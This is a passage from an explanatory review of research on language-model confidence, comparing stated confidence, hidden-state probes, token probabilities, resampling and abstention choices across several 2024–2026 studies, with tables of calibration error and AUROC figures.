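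Sampling agreement could show whether York was a stable answer. Xi and colleagues drew 20 answers to each training question, so they could calculate it, but the paper's appendices give no agreement figure for this question. "Around 85%" would be honest if 14 or more of the 20 answers were York, and "I think" would be honest if 10 to 15 were, so both would be honest only at 14 or 15. The result would also depend on the sampling temperature of 1.5, which tends to lower agreement.

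### Calibration over thousands of answers

Xi and colleagues trained the probe only on TriviaQA and tested it on four sets of factual questions, with 1,000 questions from each and ten answers per question. EntityQuestions asks about people, places and works, NQ-open is drawn from Natural Questions, and SimpleQA consists of hard questions with short answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

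| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 |

The probe had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC on every set, and a second reasoning model, Ministral-3-8B, followed the same pattern. The average token probability of the answer was worse calibrated than the stated confidence. Its ECE for Qwen3-14B was 0.251 on TriviaQA and 0.897 on SimpleQA.

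The probe's ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA is less impressive than it looks, because the model got only 6.6% of the answers right and a confidence of 0 for every answer would have had an ECE of 0.066. Still, the probe adjusted to these questions, although it was trained on ones the model usually got right and had no input indicating that these would be harder. Stated confidence hardly adjusted and must have averaged roughly 0.73 to produce an ECE of 0.661. Judged by the probe, the typical stated number on SimpleQA therefore overclaims by about 0.6.

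On TriviaQA, the overclaiming is concentrated in the questions where the model stated the least confidence. Xi and colleagues sorted the questions into ten equal groups by average stated confidence. In the lowest group, the model stated 0.675, the probe gave 0.191, and 14% of the answers were right. The gap between stated confidence and the probe was 0.48 in that group, 0.47, 0.41 and 0.31 in the next three, and at most 0.10 in the other six. With a tolerance of 0.15, the average stated confidence counts as overclaiming in the four lowest groups and as honest in the rest.

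When Qwen3-14B states 95% or more on trivia, its stated confidence usually agrees with the probe, but when it states 80% or 85%, the probe usually reads far lower. In the two groups whose stated confidence averaged 0.803 and 0.866, the probe averaged 0.337 and 0.461. The probe's reading of 0.665 for York is high for an answer with 85% stated confidence.

### Easy questions or right answers

A probe can be well calibrated and still fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine right on the first and one right on the second. A probe that gives every answer to the first question 0.9 and every answer to the second 0.1 has an ECE of 0. Pairing each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The right answer has the higher value in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the wrong answer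 has the higher value in one, so the AUROC is 0.90. But the probe gives all answers to the same question the same value, so it does no better than guessing among them.

Xi and colleagues found that their probe is worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question than at separating them across all questions. On the 1,019 questions where Qwen3-14B's ten answers included both right and wrong ones, the probe's AUROC within each question averaged 0.650, compared with 0.637 for how often the model gave the answer and 0.596 for stated confidence. On TriviaQA alone, the probe's within-question average was 0.743, compared with 0.948 overall. Picking the answer with the highest probe reading from 16 samples was right on 77.8% of TriviaQA questions, and picking the most common answer was right on 76.8%. The most any method of picking could have reached was 86.0%, the share of questions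 where at least one of the 16 answers was right.

So the York reading may show that the model tends to get questions like this one right about two-thirds of the time, and give little information about York itself. If the model answers Glasgow in 13 of 20 attempts and York in the other seven, a probe that mostly tracks the question would still give York a high reading. York's sampling agreement would be 0.35, and both "around 85%" and "I think" would overclaim.

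Sampling agreement misses repeated misconceptions by design, and the probe also misses most of them. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B the same multiple-choice exam questions with the options in four different orders. On questions where it chose the same wrong answer in every order, it was right in 4.4% of its attempts. Its stated confidence on these questions averaged 0.889, and the probe's estimate averaged 0.674. Judged by the probe, the stated confidence is 0.215 too high, but the probe's own estimate is more than 0.6 above the model's accuracy.

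### Is the readout the model's belief?

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) calls its classifiers "belief probes" and explicitly makes an assumption behind many probe studies, that such probes approximately recover the degrees of belief a model gives to statements. Two of its probe types learn from statements labeled true or false.

The main objection is that these labels come from the experimenter. A probe trained on correctness finds whatever in the hidden state best predicts whether an answer is right. That might be the model's confidence, but it might also be how often the topic appears in the training text, or how much a question resembles others the model gets right. A blood test can detect an illness the patient doesn't know about. Similarly, a hidden state can contain evidence of an error without that evidence functioning as doubt in the model.

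Two papers support the objection. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a conclusion follows from its premises, with an AUROC of 0.962. A probe given only the conclusion still reached 0.817. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion was. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

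The probe's readout also depends on the questions used to train it. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe to 500 math problems, of which Qwen3-14B solved about 94%. The probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for stated confidence. But its ECE was 0.398, against 0.045 for stated confidence, which implies that the probe averaged roughly 0.55. Measured against this probe, a stated confidence of 95% would overclaim by about 40 percentage points, even though it nearly matches the model's accuracy. A probe trained on math would give a different result for the same statement.

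Researchers can avoid the answer key by training a probe for consistency. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes a method from Burns and colleagues that uses the probe's output q for a statement and r for its opposite. Training reduces:

(q + r − 1)² + min(q, r)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second favors readings close to 0 or 1. This suits finding what a model takes to be true, but not measuring how sure it is. If a model were 60% sure, the accurate readings of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a loss of 0.16, while readings of 1 and 0 would give a loss of 0. The paper also suggests that a model's beliefs, where they exist, come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and it proposes a separate probe for each layer. On that view, the model may not have a single confidence value to recover.

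The reply to this objection is that the probe reads information in the model's own hidden states, whoever supplied the labels. A probe has no knowledge of European cities, so it cannot produce a useful estimate unless the hidden state contains one. Xi and colleagues tested whether the visible text would work as well by training the same kind of classifier on the length of the reasoning, the stated confidence, the number of hesitations and the token probability. On the three question sets other than TriviaQA, this classifier's average ECE was 0.332, compared with 0.062 for the probe.

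Other studies support this reply. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a model trained to forecast events had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains tested, and they were better calibrated when they read the hidden state after the model had worked out a solution. Xi and colleagues also retrained a model to state the probe's numbers, after which its stated confidence was far better calibrated.

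A model's answers can leave out information that a probe finds in its hidden states. In an extreme case from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a small Qwen model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, though it followed in only half of them. A probe on the same model separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. When the invalid conclusions used exactly the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the full probe still reached 0.915, while the probe without the premises fell to 0.592, so plausible wording cannot explain the full probe's result.

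This shows that the information exists, but a belief normally also guides what someone says and does. The small Qwen model's "yes" to an invalid conclusion would count as overclaiming if judged by the probe, but the answer is hard to call dishonest if the model says "yes" whatever its hidden state contains. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) makes the related point that a successful probe of a model's internal state need not predict its behavior. Liu, Casper and colleagues also cautioned that a model may not use a feature that a probe can find.

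There is some evidence that models use the information that probes read from their hidden states. *Not One Belief* (2026) follows Qwen2.5-7B through short conversations, with a probe that the researchers trained on the first answer and then left unchanged. When the user replied, the probe's readout moved with the answer the model kept. We would expect this if the readout reflected the model's commitment to an answer, though a readout can also move with a behavior without causing it.

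A better test would change the hidden state along the accuracy direction and check whether the model hedges more, changes its answer or declines to answer. Miao and Ungar's main steering experiments changed it along the stated-confidence direction, which shows what controls the number a model gives but not whether the accuracy signal affects anything else. The two directions differ too much for results about one to be applied to the other. Xi and colleagues cite a finding that stated confidence follows a model's readiness to commit to an answer more closely than its chance of being right.

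Until such a test succeeds, a correctness-trained probe is safer to use as a measure of calibration for single answers than as a measure of belief. For York, if the tolerance is 0.15, the probe supports the claim that the stated 85% was higher than the evidence in the model's hidden state justified, but not the claim that the model was 66.5% sure and reported something else.

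## Reasoning traces scored by three confidence estimators

In the York example, the hedge appeared only in the model's reasoning trace. A trace can run to thousands of words and mix flat assertions with doubts, and readers may take it as a sign of how sure the model is. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a team at Yale University scored such traces by comparing the decisiveness of each step with three estimates of the model's confidence in it.

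The team tested seven open models on five question sets: AIME (competition mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many fields), LegalBench (legal tasks), and MuSR (short stories that call for inference). The main comparison covers DeepSeek-R1-8B, which was trained on the traces of a much larger DeepSeek model, and QwQ-32B. The team split each trace into steps at blank lines, and a second language model rated how decisive each step was from 0 to 1.

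### How the three estimators work

Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) uses the model's hidden states, but it is not a probe, because nobody trains it on right and wrong answers. It compares the hidden states of the tokens in one step with those in the step before and keeps the links between the most similar tokens. It then averages the probabilities of the linked tokens in the new step. The hidden states therefore only determine which token probabilities count. Finally, RCC blends the result q with its value for the previous step:

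RCC for this step = 0.4 × q + 0.6 × RCC for the previous step

If the previous value is 0.90 and the new step has a q of 0.50, RCC gives 0.74, so a sudden drop in confidence shows up late and weakened.

DeepConf uses token probabilities alone. For each token, it averages the negative log probabilities of the five most likely candidates. This average is high when one candidate dominates, because the other four are then very improbable. Averaging over the step gives a score with no upper limit, so the team divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1. They chose 8 based on the range of scores in early experiments.

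The resulting score is not a probability, so a DeepConf value of 0.60 doesn't mean a 60% chance. If the top candidate has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, the score is 3.69 ÷ 8, or 0.46. Five candidates at 0.20 each give the lowest possible score, 0.20, so DeepConf can never match wording that expresses almost no confidence. If 100 tokens were equally likely, the score would be 0.58, higher than when the top candidate has a probability of 0.96, though real distributions are seldom that flat.

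The third estimator, resampling, applies sampling agreement to single steps. The team kept the question and all the earlier steps, had the model write the next passage ten more times, and used a small language model to judge whether each new passage was consistent with the original step. The confidence is the share of consistent passages. They did this for up to 20 steps per trace, and a check with up to 100 steps gave almost the same averages.

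Ten samples give a noisy estimate for a single step. If the true rate is 0.70, the standard error is about 0.14, nearly as large as the tolerance of 0.15. Averaging over 20 steps reduces it to about 0.03. Resampling also keeps the earlier steps fixed, so steps that follow consistently from a mistake can all have high confidence.

### When the average gap changes sign

The table shows average decisiveness and confidence, with the gap between them in brackets, for three of the ten combinations of model and question set.

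| Model and questions | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.834 | 0.763 (+0.071) | 0.909 (−0.075) | 0.734 (+0.100) |
| QwQ-32B, MuSR | 0.541 | 0.736 (−0.195) | 0.665 (−0.124) | 0.806 (−0.265) |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.545 | 0.820 (−0.275) | 0.607 (−0.062) | 0.700 (−0.155) |

On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-8B's average expressed confidence is higher than its RCC and resampling scores and lower than its DeepConf score. All three gaps are within the tolerance of 0.15, so the average wording counts as honest on every estimator. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would overclaim on RCC and resampling and underclaim on DeepConf. At 0.08, it would overclaim on resampling and count as honest on the other two.

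The negative gap on DeepConf also depends on dividing the raw score by 8. An average of 0.909 corresponds to a raw score of about 7.27. Dividing by 10 instead would give 0.73, or slightly more if some steps had reached the cap, and the gap would change from −0.075 to about +0.11. The wording would then be more confident than all three estimators indicate, even though the model and its text were the same.

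These averages also understate the gaps in single steps, because positive and negative gaps cancel. The team's faithfulness score ignores the sign of each gap and gives equal weight to each part of the confidence range that a model uses. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on AIME, the score was 0.788 with both RCC and DeepConf and 0.661 with resampling, so typical gaps in single steps were roughly 0.21 and 0.34, well beyond the tolerance.

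QwQ-32B on HLE shows a clearer conflict. Its average wording underclaims by 0.275 on RCC and by 0.155 on resampling, which is just past the tolerance, but counts as honest on DeepConf. Only 11.2% of its answers were right, so its wording was 0.433 more confident than its accuracy justified. This comparison with accuracy is rough because decisiveness covers every step, and a trace with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps.

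The three estimators lead to different verdicts in four of the ten combinations, all involving QwQ-32B. Under DeepConf, the average wording counts as honest in all ten. In five, the wording is too confident under one estimator and too cautious under another, though most of these gaps are small.

### Which estimator follows the wording

The rank correlation between a step's decisiveness and its confidence was 0.445 for DeepConf, 0.210 for RCC and 0.163 for resampling. Across whole traces, it was 0.631 for DeepConf and 0.104 for resampling. A reader who guesses a model's confidence from its wording would therefore do moderately well if DeepConf measures confidence, but hardly better than chance if resampling does.

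This doesn't make DeepConf the best measure of confidence, because it is calculated from the same words that the judge rates for decisiveness. Few words are likely to follow "The answer is", but many could follow "Hmm, maybe", so some of the correlation may come from writing style. Choosing DeepConf because it fits the wording would also be circular, as was Liu and colleagues' decision to set aside the signals that matched hedges poorly.

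### Reasoning training and hesitant wording

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the team compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained further on two million mathematics and science reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA.

| Model | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 800 |
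| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning version | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 8,100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 7,300 |

Qwen's reasoning version was less decisive than its chat version by 0.375, while its confidence was 0.014 higher on RCC and 0.087 lower on DeepConf. The chat version's average wording is honest on both estimators, with gaps of about +0.05, but the reasoning version underclaims by 0.341 on RCC and 0.238 on DeepConf. Llama followed the same pattern, and both models became less decisive on AIME by smaller amounts. The team concludes that reasoning training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution match their internal confidence.

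That conclusion is plausible for these estimators, but it is tentative. RCC and DeepConf both depend on token probabilities, and a model that has learned to write "Wait, let me check" will give those words a high probability. A fluent expression of doubt can therefore get a high confidence value. The comparison also didn't include resampling, which might have behaved differently.

The team also scored different kinds of text from the two versions. For a reasoning model, they scored the working, which users may never read. A chat model has no separate working, so they scored its whole reply. Part of the drop in decisiveness may only reflect that the models learned from people to write more tentatively in rough notes than in finished answers.

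The judge's instructions may have added to the drop. They include example ratings, one of which gives 0.011 to a question put to the reader. Reasoning traces are full of questions such as "could it be Oxford?", which may get scores near 0 although they don't assert anything. Another example gives 0.267 to a sentence containing "are likely to", although people read "likely" as about 0.70. The judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.629 on longer passages, compared with 0.884 on short answers.

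Other kinds of training had the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, had high DeepConf values but much less decisive wording, and its faithfulness on HLE was 0.546. DeepSeek-R1-8B, which has the same base model but learned from DeepSeek's traces, was more decisive and had lower DeepConf values, and its faithfulness was 0.785. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make hedges unfaithful, and much seems to depend on whose traces a model learns to imitate.

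MetaFaith's prompts had helped ordinary chat models, but here they hardly changed average faithfulness on any of the three estimators. Answers often improved, however. For example, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 62.8% to 77.2%.

### One legal answer and its trace

In one LegalBench question, the model must decide whether a quoted sentence about powers of attorney overrules an earlier court holding. QwQ-32B correctly answered "No", but its reasoning trace expressed less confidence than the answer did. The trace included "I'm uncertain because the absence of prior case details makes it speculative", and the average decisiveness of its steps was 0.565.

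The table gives the verdict on the trace under each estimator. The last column applies the same confidence values to the final "No" as if it were an unhedged statement. This is an approximation, because the values are averages over the steps of the trace.

| Estimator | Confidence | Trace (0.565) | Final "No" (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.726 | −0.161, underclaiming | +0.274, overclaiming |
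| DeepConf | 0.676 | −0.111, honest | +0.324, overclaiming |
| Resampling | 0.880 | −0.315, underclaiming | +0.120, honest |

On RCC, the trace is too cautious and the answer is too certain. On DeepConf, the trace is honest and the answer overclaims. On resampling, the trace is too cautious and the answer is honest. The RCC result for the trace is marginal, since raising the tolerance from 0.15 to 0.17 would make it honest. Unlike GPT-4's wolf answer, this case has a wording that would count as honest on all three estimators. People read "very good chance" as about 0.81, and any stated confidence between 0.73 and 0.826 is within 0.15 of all three values.

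Two MuSR traces show that resampling can assign more confidence to a wrong answer than to a right one. In the story, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and wrongly chose the dashboard, while DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps and correctly chose the cabin. Resampling gave QwQ's trace a confidence of 1.000 and DeepSeek's 0.535. QwQ's trace had a decisiveness of 0.667, so it underclaimed by 0.333. DeepSeek's had a decisiveness of 0.695, so it overclaimed by 0.160. A model can easily repeat a short, simple mistake when resampled, but a long argument has many points where it could have written something else.

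### Longer reasoning brings two signals level

The three estimators disagree about the same text, but other evidence suggests that reasoning can bring confidence signals closer together. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary. The study tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions about facts and mathematics, and set a token budget to control the length of the reasoning. When the model stopped early, the software added "Wait," and made it continue.

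Without any reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With the longest reasoning it reached 0.88, the same as semantic entropy calculated from ten short answers. On factual questions, longer reasoning made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though it didn't make the answers more accurate.

Podolak and Verma suggest that the number of tokens matters more than the method, because both methods let the model explore alternative answers. They also compared the methods at about 220 tokens, the total that ten short answers used.

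| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy, about 220 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Facts | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

At the same token budget, semantic entropy was still clearly better overall than stated confidence, and the two were close only on factual questions. In mathematics, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to catch up. The two methods were also used to score different answers. Semantic entropy was applied to the most common of the ten short answers, which was right on 37% of the questions, while stated confidence was applied to the answer given after 220 tokens of reasoning, which was right on 55%.

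Two signals with exactly the same AUROC can still assign different confidence to the same answer. Suppose signal A gives two right answers 0.90 and 0.40, signal B gives them 0.40 and 0.90, and both give two wrong answers 0.50 and 0.30. Each signal ranks three of the four right-wrong pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75, and they also have the same ECE. But if the model words the first answer as "It is probably X", which expresses a confidence of 0.70, the statement underclaims by 0.20 relative to signal A and overclaims by 0.30 relative to signal B.

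Podolak and Verma used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate from the reasoning trace how uncertain the final answer was. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.841, and the original model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.851. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.57, so they often ordered the same questions differently.

The scales can differ too, since semantic entropy has no value that corresponds to "probably". After the model had reasoned, its stated confidence in this experiment averaged about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. That difference is enough to rank many answers correctly, but 80% is still far too high for a wrong answer. Judged by these averages, an unhedged right answer is honest, with a gap of +0.05, and an unhedged wrong answer overclaims by 0.20.

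Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no hidden confidence it can consult, and that reliable estimates appear only after it writes out alternatives. Their experiment, which used one model and a small set of questions, shows only that the model couldn't state a useful number without reasoning. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted accuracy from hidden states before the model had written anything, which suggests that the information can exist before the model can report it.

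### Stated numbers that cluster near the top

Reasoning models often state nearly the same confidence whatever the question. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B to about 37,000 mathematics questions, ten per question. In all three models, stated confidence was concentrated on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

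On eight sets of mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B was right 59% of the time on average and had an ECE of 0.344. On eight sets of general questions, it was right 45% of the time and had an ECE of 0.469. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 0.94 on the mathematics questions and 0.92 on the general ones, a drop of about 2 points compared with a 14-point drop in accuracy.

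Stated confidence is a poor basis for judging individual answers from a model that gives nearly the same value every time. If the model states 0.95 for almost every answer, "It is X" is nearly always honest and "It is probably X" nearly always underclaims by 0.25. The verdict then depends almost entirely on the wording of the answer.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the clustering remains even when a model is rewarded for stating accurate confidence. One reward they tested gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. After training with it, Qwen3-8B still gave its three most common confidence values in 68% of responses on mathematics. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was less than 10 points lower.

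Their explanation is that a model learns only from the numbers it tries. In their analysis, the push toward a particular number is proportional to how often the model already states it:

push = probability of stating the number × (its expected reward − average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 0.30 chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.30. The expected penalties are 0.63 and 0.21, so stating 0.30 is better. If the model states 0.30 only 2% of the time, the push toward it is 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If it stated each number half the time, the push would be about 0.106, roughly 13 times as strong.

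Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the model on responses with confidence values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and then applied the reward. For the first stage, they replaced each stated number with the average of two values: the share of 50 attempts at the question that were right, and 1 or 0 for whether that response was right. If 20 of the 50 attempts were right, a right response got 0.70 and a wrong one got 0.20. With this training, the share of mathematics responses that gave one of the three most common numbers fell to 21%, and the ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086. The targets come from an answer key, as a probe's labels do, so the improvement shows that a model can learn to state its chance of being right, but not that the earlier 0.95 misreported a confidence the model already had.

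## Stated confidence against the later choice to answer or abstain

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence mostly shows how ready it is to stand by its answer. The study compares the confidence models stated with their later choices to answer or abstain. On this view, a model that states 0.95 for nearly every answer may not be reporting its chance of being right.

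### The two phases

In the first phase, a model answers a question. A separate prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The model picks one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and each phrase is scored as the midpoint of its probability range, from 0.05 to 0.95. The non-reasoning models also give a number from 0 to 100. These prompts don't mention a later decision.

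In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again and replies "A" to give that answer to a fictitious user or "B" to abstain, which stands for "I don't know". The standard prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe than sorry. A neutral version leaves the warning out.

The design comes from animal experiments in which a rat chooses a port by smell and then decides whether to wait there for a delayed reward. Its willingness to wait is the measure of its confidence. Kumaran instead measured confidence first and used it to predict the later choice.

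The four non-reasoning models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, with reasoning switched off in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. They answered SimpleQA, rewritten with four options per question, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. The four reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on. They answered the same questions, plus hard questions from SuperGPQA and free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

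For the non-reasoning models, Kumaran also took the token probability of the chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling. This adjusts the probabilities as a sampling temperature T does, with T chosen to minimize expected calibration error (ECE) on a separate set of questions. The fitted values of T ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, which lowers high probabilities sharply. At 4.1, the value for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, scaling reduces a probability of 0.90 to 0.43 if the other three options share the rest equally.

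### What each signal predicted

Scaled token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the confidence phrases. An AUROC can also measure how well a signal predicts whether the model later answers or abstains. In that case, it is the chance that an answer the model later gave had higher confidence than one it withheld. The table shows both AUROCs, using cross-validated figures that differ slightly from the ranges above.

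| Model and questions | Phrase, correctness | Phrase, later choice | Token probability, correctness | Token probability, later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
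| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

In all eight combinations, the phrases predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference of 0.13. For scaled token probability, the median difference was 0.02. The medians were similar with the neutral prompt, at 0.16 for the phrases and 0.01 for scaled token probability.

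On average, the confidence phrases and the token probabilities predicted the later choice to answer or abstain about equally well (0.74 and 0.73), but the phrases were much worse at predicting correctness. Individual models varied a lot. In Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the phrases predicted the choice far better than token probability did, and in GPT-4o the reverse was true.

### Removing what token probability explains

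A confidence signal can predict whether a model answers or abstains better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if the signal contains only evidence about correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer it rates below 0.50 and gives the rest, its ratings predict its choices perfectly, although a right answer and a wrong one may both be rated 0.70.

To test this explanation, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts each phrase's value from the scaled token probability, then subtracted the prediction from the actual value to get a leftover. If the line predicts 0.75 for an answer and the model says "Almost certain" (0.95), the leftover is +0.20. Kumaran reasoned that if stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the evidence, the leftovers would be noise and predict nothing.

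The leftovers predicted the later choice in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but their median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. This rules out the explanation that the phrases predict choices because they contain evidence about correctness that token probability misses, since such evidence would also have predicted correctness. After the subtraction, the phrases kept 90% of their power to predict Gemma 4's choices on SimpleQA but only 17% for GPT-4o.

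Token probability still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the later choice (0.63) after the reverse subtraction, which removed whatever the phrases explain. What remained of each signal after subtraction did not differ reliably in how well it predicted the choice (p = 0.23), so the evidence that the signals differ is strongest for correctness.

The analysis also doesn't distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken judgment. If a model wrongly judges an answer very likely to be right, and both its phrase and its later choice follow from that judgment, the leftovers would predict the choice but not correctness, as Kumaran found. They would predict neither only if errors in the rating didn't affect the choice. On this reading, the phrase is a sincere but inaccurate estimate of correctness. Similar prompts may also help link the rating to the choice, since both come from a prompt that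 shows the model its earlier answer, while the token probability comes from one that doesn't.

### Reasoning models

The reasoning models saw their own traces both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to give it. The phrases they used to rate answers predicted this later choice better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%, so the pattern doesn't depend on how hard the questions were.

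Kumaran could compute a token-based signal in only seven of the 16 cases, and in those it was no longer clearly better than the phrases. The phrases separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven. On HLE, for example, Gemini's phrases had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for its token probability.

Kumaran warns that one answer token captures little of a reasoning model's uncertainty, which is spread over the whole trace. Once the trace reaches an answer, the final token is close to certain even if the earlier reasoning was uncertain. Kumaran therefore usually cut the trace at 95% of its length and asked the model for its current answer. For Gemini on SuperGPQA, the reading at that point was near chance (0.52), and a reading after the full trace reached only 0.58. Subtracting such a weak signal from stated confidence removes little, so the subtraction test is much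 less informative for reasoning models. As with other models, their phrases match their later choices better than they match the truth.

### "I am 90% sure"

Suppose a non-reasoning model picks one of four options and says, "I am 90% sure." Its scaled token probability is 0.43. In 20 later runs of the second-phase prompt, the model gives the user that answer 19 times.

| Signal | Reading | Gap | Verdict |
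|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled token probability | 0.43 | +0.47 | Overclaiming |
| Share of runs in which it gives the answer | 0.95 | −0.05 | Honest |

The sentence is honest as a report of readiness to commit but overclaims as a report of evidence, though both verdicts need qualifying. With GPT-4o's scaling on SimpleQA, a scaled probability of 0.43 can come from a raw one of 0.90, and the sentence is exactly honest when measured against the raw figure. Fitting to an answer key makes the scaled figure a better estimate of the chance of being right, but not a better record of the model's own state, as with the rescaled numbers of Tian and colleagues, so the overclaim is partly a calibration error.

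The readiness figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that answers in 95% of runs isn't necessarily 95% sure of its answer. Kumaran's data have only one choice per answer, and one choice shows at most that confidence was above the level the model requires to answer. If that level is 0.80, the model's confidence is between 0.80 and 1.00, and "I am 90% sure" is honest anywhere in that range. If the level is 0.50, the same statement could overstate the model's confidence by as much as 0.40.

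### When a model forms its stated confidence

If a model's stated confidence came directly from the probability of its answer, the two signals would rarely conflict. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether it does, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with TriviaQA questions. Their prompt gave the question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a confidence phrase. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so the state at the line break cannot reflect the request.

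The researchers added a high-confidence or low-confidence direction to the hidden state at the line break, and the model's stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. The same change one token later had no effect. They also copied the state at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The second question's rating fell, although its text and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions didn't cause the same drop.

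To test where the rating came from, the researchers stopped the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. With a shorter prompt, blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. This suggests that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it has written it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

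That stored evaluation differs from the token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. Changing the state just before the answer, which determines the probabilities of the answer's first token, didn't affect stated confidence. The main results also held in Qwen2.5-7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, though in Magistral the information also seemed to be spread over the reasoning trace.

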